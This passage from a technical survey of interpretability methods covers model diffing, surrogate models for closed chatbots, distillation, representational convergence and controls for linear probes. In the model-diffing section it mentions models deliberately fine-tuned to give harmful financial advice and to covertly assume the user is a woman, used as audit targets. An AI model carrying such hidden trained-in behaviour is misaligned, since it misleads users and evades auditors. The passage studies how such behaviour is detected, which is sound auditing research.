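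Further queries can extend such a finding. In 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that certain maths prompts were correlated with responses containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu 3 new prompts that varied the suspected triggers one by one. Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and used it more often when a problem had several parts and a named character, even in some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tulu 3's base model, never used it. The autoencoder suggested which properties of the prompts to vary, and the controlled prompts provided good evidence that Tulu 3's use of the phrase depends on those properties.

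### Language models that describe the differences

The term "model diffing" now covers two different ways of finding out how two models differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal representations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models together, so its directions describe the models under study. Changing some of those directions altered the outputs, for example by switching censorship of topics sensitive in China on or off. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) covers methods that need only the models' responses.

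Kempf and colleagues improved the simpler approach of asking a language model, to test whether the autoencoder was worth the extra effort. Their version gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt and two responses and asks for a list of differences. It replaces the two models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same topic, and groups similar differences together. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis. The method then assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's original differences, and drops the group if that model is named in less than 65% of them.

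Kempf and colleagues also changed the autoencoder method by giving the reader the prompts as well as the responses. Jiang and colleagues had given it only the responses, but the meaning of a response can depend on its prompt. For example, "Yes, you should do it" could answer a question about helping a friend or about hurting one.

Both methods generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts. On 500 new prompts, a judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which of two responses fitted a hypothesis better, or that neither did. It did not know which model the hypothesis favoured, and the order of the responses was random. This gave two measures:

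frequency = pairs where the hypothesis applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it applies and identifies the right model / pairs where it applies

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a hypothesis that is barely better than chance. Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interest and for abstraction, and recorded the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the original data.

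In the first of three comparisons, one model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis about this was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of pairs. The closest autoencoder hypothesis was right 96.5% of the time and applied to 17.2% of pairs. Only the language model method found that the altered Qwen's responses were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

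A comparison of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed changes that Google had not documented. The language model and autoencoder methods both showed that the newer release used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. The language model's description was that the release used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method showed more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. The language model's descriptions were typically more abstract, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder's.

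Neither method was consistently better on the other measures. The autoencoder's hypotheses were more accurate for the two Gemini releases (72.3% against 63.4%), and both methods averaged above 87% in the other two comparisons. The judge accepted more of the language model's hypotheses overall. These measures do not cover the token savings that Jiang and colleagues reported. The judge is a weak point for both methods. In a later check, it decided that one response assumed a female reader because of the phrase "especially for women", but that another response with the same phrase did not.

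The autoencoder method and the language model performed about equally, which is less surprising given that both receive only the same text from the models being compared. The autoencoder method also uses activations and a dictionary of features, but these belong to the reader model that processes the text. Both methods therefore support the same kind of comparative claim about behaviour.

The remaining comparison involved a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, though both detected side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive responses. To find out why, Kempf and colleagues reviewed the 1,000 prompts and judged that only 57 were likely to bring out the assumption. They sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the altered and the original model. Fewer than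 7% of responses from either model assumed a female user, with no significant difference between them. A question about what to wear to a wedding did reveal the assumption, so better-chosen prompts might have been enough to find it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it too, but none of the methods they compared used such access.

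## Checking whether a surrogate answers for the same reasons

Researchers often use an open model as a surrogate for a commercial chatbot, because they can read and change all of the open model's activations. They then need a reason to think their findings also hold for the chatbot. Matching answers are a weak reason, as the two networks that add modulo 12 showed. Chlenski and colleagues propose first checking whether the two models make similar predictions, then whether the same parts of the input matter to both. If both models are open, they also propose checking whether the models' internal states respond similarly when the input changes.

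### From two log-probabilities to an attribution

The tests use questions with a fixed set of answers. In BoolQ, the main benchmark, a model receives a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". Let z be the model's final vector after its last rescaling, and let u(t) be the column of the output matrix that belongs to token t. The token's score is z·u(t), and its log-probability is

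log P(t) = z·u(t) − C,

where C is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z·u(s)) over every token s in the vocabulary. C is not linear in z, and an outsider can't work it out from a few log-probabilities. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels in a difference:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u(true) − u(false)) = z·v.

This difference ℓ is the log-odds of "true", and it is exactly linear in z. (Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the relation approximate in practice.)

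Leave-one-out attribution measures how much one segment of the prompt matters. The researcher deletes segment i, runs the model again, and records the change in log-odds. If the deletion moves the final vector from z to z′, the attribution is

Δℓ(i) = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without i) = (z − z′)·v.

Suppose the question is whether a museum opens on Mondays. One sentence in the passage says that it closes only on Tuesdays, and another mentions its Monday tours. Let v = (1, −1) and let the final vector for the full prompt be (3, 1). Then ℓ = 2, and "true" is about 7.4 times as likely as "false". Without the Tuesday sentence, the vector is (1, 2) and ℓ = −1, so that sentence has an attribution of 3. Without the tours sentence, the vector is (5, 3) and ℓ is still 2, so that sentence has an attribution of 0. Deleting the tours sentence moves the vector further than deleting the Tuesday sentence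 (2.8 units compared with 2.2), but ℓ stays the same because the movement is at a right angle to v. Another model could also have ℓ = 2 on the full prompt but attributions of 0 and 3, in which case it would give the same answer with the same confidence but base it on the tours sentence.

Attributions are measured by changing the input, so they support claims about which parts of the input an answer depends on. However, they can miss evidence that the passage repeats. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

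### How far eleven models agreed

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 BoolQ prompts, which they split into 27,516 sentence-level segments. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they computed the squared correlation, r², between the two models' predictions and between their attributions. An r² of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, and predictions agreed more than attributions in every pair.

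Random variation between runs explains very little of the gap, since repeated runs put the ceiling for attributions at 0.913 or higher. Some agreement arises only because both models need the question. To estimate this floor, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same replies from both models, which left an r² of 0.175. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so most of the agreement about passages depends on the sentences' content.

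The figure for predictions is harder to interpret. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o, it was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer classes. Two models that usually answer correctly both have high log-odds on the true questions and low log-odds on the false ones, so a line through the two clusters fits well even if one model's confidence is unrelated to the other's within each cluster.

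Over all pairs, the medians within the two classes were 0.498 and 0.407 for predictions, and 0.428 and 0.429 for attributions. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, and agreement was higher on attributions than on predictions. The medians for predictions were 0.214 when the answer was "true" and 0.197 when it was "false", against 0.559 and 0.508 for attributions. This selection keeps only log-odds of one sign, which narrows their range and tends to lower the correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present the reversal as a diagnostic. Still, it means that the finding that models agree on answers more than on reasons is partly a result of pooling the two classes. Sentence-level agreement on attributions was moderate in all of these selections. Pooled predictions are still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs that agreed most on predictions nearly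 always agreed most on attributions too (rank correlation 0.94).

The other benchmarks gave the same order for the pooled medians:

| Benchmark | Task | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | Answer a true-or-false question about a passage | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | The same | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 0.224 | 0.152 |
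| ANLI, three rounds | Decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
| RACE | Answer a four-choice question about a text | 0.791 | 0.334 |

ANLI and RACE questions have more than two possible answers, so their figures use a multi-answer counterpart of r² and are not comparable in size with the others. On ANLI, the models accessed through APIs also omitted between 13.5% and 51% of the label scores, which the researchers replaced with a low value.

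Internal similarity was a poor substitute for attributions. Attention weights record how much a model draws on each earlier token. Averaged over heads and layers, they agreed across open models with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention weights explained only about 0.2% of the variance in another model's attributions. Attention weights have no sign, so they cannot show which way a sentence pushes the answer, but they also predicted the size of the effect poorly, with an r² of only about 0.20. Qwen's smallest model attended to the same tokens as the larger Qwen models, although its predictions and attributions were unlike those of every other model.

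One internal measurement did better, namely how far an open model's final vector moved when the researchers deleted a sentence from the passage. This distance explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of another model's attribution, so a surrogate's internals can help predict which sentences matter to a target. They helped less with direction, as the angle between the movement and v had a median r² of only 0.201 between open models.

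These averages include some prompts on which a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence in the passage supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining prompts. Guessing would have matched GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not identify these prompts. The surrogate was much less useful for explaining mistakes, which matters to an auditor who wants to know why a chatbot fails. Across six models behind APIs, the match rate in the top third fell to between 40% and 49% when the target was wrong and Qwen was right.

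### Whether a student inherits its teacher's mechanism

None of these surrogates had been trained to imitate its target. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, often including its full next-token probabilities. If this also transferred the teacher's mechanism, researchers could learn how a closed chatbot works by distilling it and studying the student.

Earlier work gave reasons to doubt that students even match their teachers' outputs. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, review a 2021 study by Stanton and colleagues in which students struggled to match their teachers' probabilities despite having enough capacity, because the training objective was hard to optimise. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that students often relied on spurious correlations. In a test with small models trained on Shakespeare, *A Functional Perspective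 on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation increased agreement mainly on wrong predictions.

Distillation somewhat increases the overlap between the inputs that matter most to a student and those that matter most to its teacher. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each combination of words in a prompt affects the score of the correct response. Before distillation, 20% to 22% of the combinations in a student's top tenth were also in its teacher's top tenth, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. After distillation, the overlap was 21% to 32%, depending on the student and the method.

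Haskins and Adams compared the internals of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with those of its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. Both models had to continue a number sequence mixed with other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The researchers disabled attention heads and MLPs one at a time to find the ones each model needed. The student had counterparts of the teacher's heads for detecting numbers, moving them to the last token and finding the next number. It had no counterpart of a head that detects repeated items, and one of its MLPs resembled two of the teacher's. The student also had less redundancy. Disabling the number-detecting head reduced the preference for the correct answer by 88% in the student and 33% in the teacher.

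Haskins and Adams also devised an alignment score. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages the similarities, with a discount when the two differ in influence on the task:

A = average of S × (1 − |I(teacher) − I(student)|),

where S is the similarity of a pair and I is a component's influence, scaled so that the largest in each model is 1. On the number task, DistilBERT was closer to its teacher BERT in average performance than DistilGPT2 was to GPT-2, but its alignment score was lower (0.89 against 0.95). The scale is generous, since GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77. The comparison shows that similar average performance is poor evidence of similar computation. It doesn't test a student that matches its teacher prompt by prompt.

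DistilGPT2 also had an advantage that an outsider's surrogate would lack, because its developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied how both models complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. An attention head that compares years in GPT-2's layer 9 had a close match in DistilGPT2's layer 4, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. DistilGPT2 probably inherited this head, and the others that Haskins and Adams matched, with the copied weights. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, yet the heads in each pair share a number (1 with 1, 4 with 4, and 11 with 11). Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead describe the match as DistilGPT2 remapping the mechanism. DistilGPT2 still lost another ability. In sentences like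 "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 chose the right recipient 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to transfer a mechanism on purpose. Their teacher was an eight-billion-parameter Llama that kept track of which object was in which box, and they matched heads in a one-billion-parameter student to teacher heads that had a similar effect on accuracy when disabled. To compare matched heads they used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which measures whether two sets of activations treat the same inputs as similar. If K and L are the tables of similarities between inputs in the two models, after centring, then

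CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²)).

CKA reaches 1 when the two tables are identical except for scale, and rotating or rescaling either set of activations does not change it. Training on the teacher's answers alone raised the average CKA of matched heads only from 0.37 to 0.41. When Wadhwa and colleagues added a penalty of 1 − CKA for each matched pair, the average reached 0.71.

CKA was part of the training objective, so its rise is unsurprising and their causal test is better evidence. They replaced internal states to measure how much each head mattered, then correlated the rankings of matched heads in student and teacher. The correlation was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 with the penalty. The answers-only student learned from labels. Training on the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information, might have aligned the heads better. Still,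 the method that worked best needed the teacher's activations, as does the newer method in *OPMD* (2026), which also trains students on intermediate states. A company could use such methods to build a smaller stand-in for its own model, but an outsider with only the chatbot's text could not.

### Whether independently trained models converge

Copying might be unnecessary if capable models develop similar internals anyway. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, is that they do. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture and training data.

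In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give some of the best evidence that language models share structure. They trained one sparse dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters from different families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. It explained 96.6% as much of the variance in the activations as dictionaries trained for each model separately, and descriptions of its entries carried over between models. The training objective encourages some of this agreement because it rewards rebuilding one model's activations from another's code. But the dictionary could hardly have done so well if the models had little structure in common.

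*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise their similarity scores. Once the scores were corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Which inputs were neighbours still matched across models, but the distances between them did not.

Similarity also depends on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models on 800 reasoning problems and split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In a separate check, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so high CKA alone is not evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

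Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict correctness in one model was right 66% of the time when applied to another. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, so they conclude that shared information about correctness has little causal influence. But the probe was weak, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing directions that contain so little information would probably change few answers anyway.

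In Usama and Chang's data, models were more alike on the maths problems that most of them solved than on those most of them failed (0.89 against 0.76), while the other subjects showed the opposite pattern. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must compute similarly, but they did not test this. The dispute over the clock and pizza networks is a reason to be cautious about assuming similar computation, even in arithmetic.

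### When a surrogate's internals count as evidence

If several open models represent the same concept, it is reasonable to look for it in a closed model too. A claim about how the closed model uses the concept needs more support. For example, a researcher who finds that a few attention heads in an open model copy a contract's date into the answer may suspect that GPT-4o works the same way, but would need more evidence to claim that it does.

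The two models would first have to agree on prompts of this kind, both in their answers and in which sentences matter. Average agreement on BoolQ is not enough, because mechanisms can vary with the wording even inside one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task within a model. Each version's circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs.

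The researcher could then use the mechanism to predict unusual errors. If the heads find the date by its position, moving a second date into that position should produce a particular wrong answer. Correctly predicting such errors in GPT-4o before running the prompts would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers, though a different mechanism might still produce the same errors.

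Testing the claim directly requires making the corresponding intervention in both models and comparing the effects, which only OpenAI can do for GPT-4o. An outsider can test it indirectly by using other open models as targets. If heads found in Llama correctly predict the effects of interventions in nine out of ten models from other families, it is reasonable to expect something similar in GPT-4o, but if they do so in only half, the Llama result is weak evidence about GPT-4o. Even a high success rate is weaker evidence when the closed model is much larger than the open ones or was trained differently.

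## Training a probe and controlling for the text

A researcher who has the target's weights can train a probe on the target's activations and doesn't need a surrogate. This takes little compute and often gives a high score, but the score is hard to interpret. The probe may have memorised which words go with which label, or the label may be obvious to any competent reader of the text. In either case, the researcher would learn little about the target.

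### From labelled cases to a held-out score

Training a probe starts with labelled cases. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model wrote a chain of thought. For every token in it, the researchers copied the activation into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by a property of the model rather than of its text, using 1 if the model then answered correctly and 0 if it didn't.

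Labels can contain errors that a probe will learn. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. On school maths problems with a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers were marked correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong at the lower limit had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have learned to predict length.

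The next choice is which layer and which tokens to read. A probe on the last token of the prompt can find only what the model computed before it began to answer, while one that reads further into the response may find the answer already written there. Kirin first tested logic puzzles by reading everything before the line reserved for the final answer, and later found that 56% of the responses in one set had stated the correct conclusion before that line. The newer test reads only the first 48 tokens and leaves out responses that already contain an answer.

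Before fitting, it helps to standardise each entry of the activations by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training data. Otherwise a few entries with large values can dominate. Logistic regression then finds the coefficients w that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2)‖w‖²,

where y is the label and p is the probe's probability for label 1. The first part is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability. If y is 1, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30. The second part discourages large coefficients, which are often a sign of overfitting. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α and chose between them using only training questions. The layer needs the same treatment, because the best of 30 layers on the test data will look good partly by luck.

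The test cases must come from different questions than the training cases, since activations from one chain of thought resemble each other. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several training rows from each item and split the rows at random, so near-copies of test rows ended up in the training data and inflated the results.

Holding out whole datasets is a harder test than holding out individual cases. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on the 29th. The best probe design had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on new cases from familiar ones. Results depended much more on which dataset was held out than on the probe design. The activations may still contain the relevant information despite such a drop. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for correctness became less accurate on unfamiliar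 datasets, but new probes fitted to those datasets still worked.

### Random labels and selectivity

The easiest control is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it on the true labels. The score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, information may have leaked from the test data or the scoring may contain an error. In a separate experiment on ranking candidate answers, Kirin's probes trained on shuffled labels chose a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing. Kirin did not find the cause, and so compared each probe with the same probe trained on shuffled labels. At one early layer, the real probe was only 6 points better.

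Shuffling breaks every link between words and labels, so it can't reveal a probe that memorises such links. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "bank" might be an adverb in every sentence. No language model can have learned these labels, and a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The measure is

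selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

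The random labels should follow whatever shortcut the probe might use, which for Mehrafarin and Konstas was the position of a token. Activations from early in a chain led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes had average AUROCs of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, compared with 0.552 and 0.532 under the second control.

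For example, Qwen's probe failed on questions about causal judgement. Its AUROC was 0.524, which was 0.042 above the second control but 0.021 below the first. A probe that passes these controls detects more than position, but the words in the chain might still predict the label.

Selectivity can also be misleadingly low. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two measures of grammatical structure. The random labels were easier to predict than the real ones because a word's identity was easier to read from the activations than its place in the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that control tasks of this kind don't apply to it because no test word appears in the training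 data, so memorising words can't help.

### Networks with random weights

A probe can pass a control task and still find nothing that the target learned in training, because even a network with random weights passes on a good deal of information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent for a probe is to randomise the target's weights, train the same probe on the result, and repeat this many times. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the real one, then

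p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied this test to BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. This can happen because a random network still gives "awful" a different vector from "superb", and a probe can learn from the labels which one goes with bad reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on random networks.

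The other layers don't necessarily lack information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the starting word vectors and remains after randomised layers process them. The control measures what the trained layers add. In a third experiment, on the small model Pythia-160m, the starting vectors for place names already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. When the researchers kept those vectors and randomised the layers above them, the figure was about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better, and the difference was clear by the end. Pythia's layers therefore do contribute to its representation of geography, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly overstated their contribution.

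Random networks also show a weakness in control tasks. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomised GPT-2's weights and found that a linear probe's accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. Accuracy should have stayed the same if the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise. The trained network evidently makes words easier to identify, so selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe.

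A probe may be about as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one, yet differ in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied more on word identity with the untrained network.

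### Why word counts are too weak an opponent

Neither control shows whether someone with only the text could have predicted the label. A text-only baseline tests this by giving another classifier the same labels and the visible text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calculates such baselines for four well-known studies. In one of them, probes on Llama-2-Chat's activations predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only n-grams (short sequences of words or characters) reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes could add almost nothing to the text. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

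To compare such results, Garg divides the probe's lead over the text by the largest lead it could have had:

share = (probe − text baseline) / (ceiling − text baseline).

Probes trained to detect whether a statement is true did well on this measure when the test statements differed from the training ones. After training on comparisons between numbers, they classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with an accuracy of 0.97, while the n-gram classifier scored 0.49. With a ceiling of 1, the share is 0.48/0.51, or 0.94. This is good evidence that the models' activations make truth easy to read, but not that they contain information the text lacks, because anyone who knows Spanish can check a translation.

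The n-gram classifier has no knowledge of Spanish, and word-count baselines have the same problem. A common one is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It can't distinguish "If the door is open, the light is on" from "If the light is on, the door is open" because their word counts are identical. A probe uses the activations of a model that learned grammar and many facts from its training data, so it may outperform these baselines only because a language model captures more of a text's meaning than word counts do. A fairer baseline is another language model, fine-tuned on the same labels and given the same text.

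Kirin's study shows how much this choice matters. Its target, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped language model, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe predicted from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the model would solve a logic puzzle. The test set contained 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, 45 of which turned out to be wrong.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
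| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF on the text | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and of the proof required | 0.686 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on the text | 0.770 |

The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.118, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.206. But DeBERTa, a language model given only the text, did as well as the probe, so the gain over TF-IDF doesn't show that the hidden states reveal something the text does not. The fine-tuned Qwen did poorly, which shows that a language model can also be a weak baseline, so it is worth trying more than one.

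DeBERTa's result is also somewhat sensitive to labelling. Some responses give more than one final answer, and when Kirin labelled them by the first answer instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose to 0.777. But on a second set of 1,164 puzzles, labelled by the first answer from the start, a fine-tuned text reader again did about as well as the probe.

Probes do sometimes outperform text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) wrote 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording and trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify what each request required. The probes were right 79% of the time on the property that the wording was meant to disguise. An n-gram classifier and a classifier on sentence embeddings from a separate language model were right about 62% of the time. This is better evidence than beating word counts, though neither baseline was a fine-tuned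 language model.

Comparing a trained probe with a baseline that had no training labels is hardly a test of the probe. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They trained a probe to predict whether that detail would noticeably lower Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the correct answer. At the best of 28 layers, the probe's AUROC was 0.760, against 0.651 for TF-IDF and 0.480 for a language model that judged the problems without any training. A classifier fitted to the same labels, but using only the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), scored 0.727, and the probe had no clear advantage over it. This classifier needs access to Qwen's output probabilities as well as the text, but not to its activations.

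Mishra and colleagues compared the two predictors on the same resampled sets of problems, which is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. They also tested a fixed probe on 15 new sets. Its AUROC was 0.820 overall but 0.667 to 0.688 among sets with the same type of irrelevant detail, so much of the overall score probably came from recognising the type of detail.

### What activations add to the text

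If the text baseline and the probe do equally well, they may be using the same information, or each may catch cases that the other misses. Subtracting one score from the other can't distinguish these possibilities. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by also giving the probe the baseline's input.

Their method uses a definition of information that takes account of the reader's ability. Let V be the set of predictors allowed, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing R is the average loss of the best predictor in V:

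H_V(Y | R) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(R)[Y],

where f(R)[Y] is the probability that f gives to the correct label. A predictor that always gives it 0.5 leaves one bit of uncertainty, and one that always gives it 0.71 leaves about half a bit. The usable information in R is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes a text. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the original does, but a linear probe can use very little of it until someone decrypts the document.

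If B is the baseline, here the text, the conditional gain from the activations R is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, so the right-or-wrong label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The text alone reduces this to 0.5 bits, as do the activations alone, and both together reduce it to 0.3. The activations therefore provide a conditional gain of 0.2 bits to someone who already has the text, even though the simple difference between the two sources is 0. This could happen if the text showed which questions were hard, while the activations showed some of that and also some of the slips on easy questions.

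To estimate the gain, a researcher trains one probe on the text features and the activations, and another on the same text features with zeros in place of the activations, then compares their losses on new cases. Hewitt and colleagues used this method to study how well ELMo's layers represent parts of speech, with each word's context-free vector as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger model, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but the conditional gain showed that the information that fades is already in the word vectors.

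Kirin's second set of puzzles gave a result similar to the imagined chatbot's, though measured in AUROC instead of bits. Token confidence combined with six facts about each puzzle, including the length of the proof, scored 0.681. The hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding them to the first set of measures raised its score by 0.053 to 0.734, with an interval for the gain from −0.006 to 0.109. The hidden states may therefore have added information beyond the puzzle's difficulty, but the test couldn't confirm it.

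An earlier version of that combined probe compressed 24,576 hidden-state entries together with a handful of other features, which is an easy mistake to make. The other features almost disappeared in the compression, so the probe was little more than a probe on hidden states, and its lead over the baseline was not a conditional gain. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards fixed this.

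The gain also depends on what the baseline includes. On the second set, once Kirin had added the facts about difficulty to a TF-IDF baseline, the hidden states improved it by only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle, which hold difficulty constant, the probe ranked the right response higher 74% of the time and TF-IDF did so 75% of the time. Even a clear gain over a strong text reader would not show that the target's own states were needed, because another model's activations might supply the same information. Cross-model baselines test for this.

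A probe that passes all of these tests shows that a property is readable from the target's activations, but not that the target uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out. If the target makes a mistake early in its reasoning, its activations may differ from those of a successful attempt, and a probe could use that difference to predict that the answer will be wrong, even if no later layer used it.

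Kirin found no evidence that Ouro uses the signal the probes detect. Steering Ouro's activations along the probe directions did not improve its answers. This doesn't prove that Ouro doesn't use the signal, because the steering may have changed the wrong thing or changed it by the wrong amount.

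## Comparing a model's own activations with another model's

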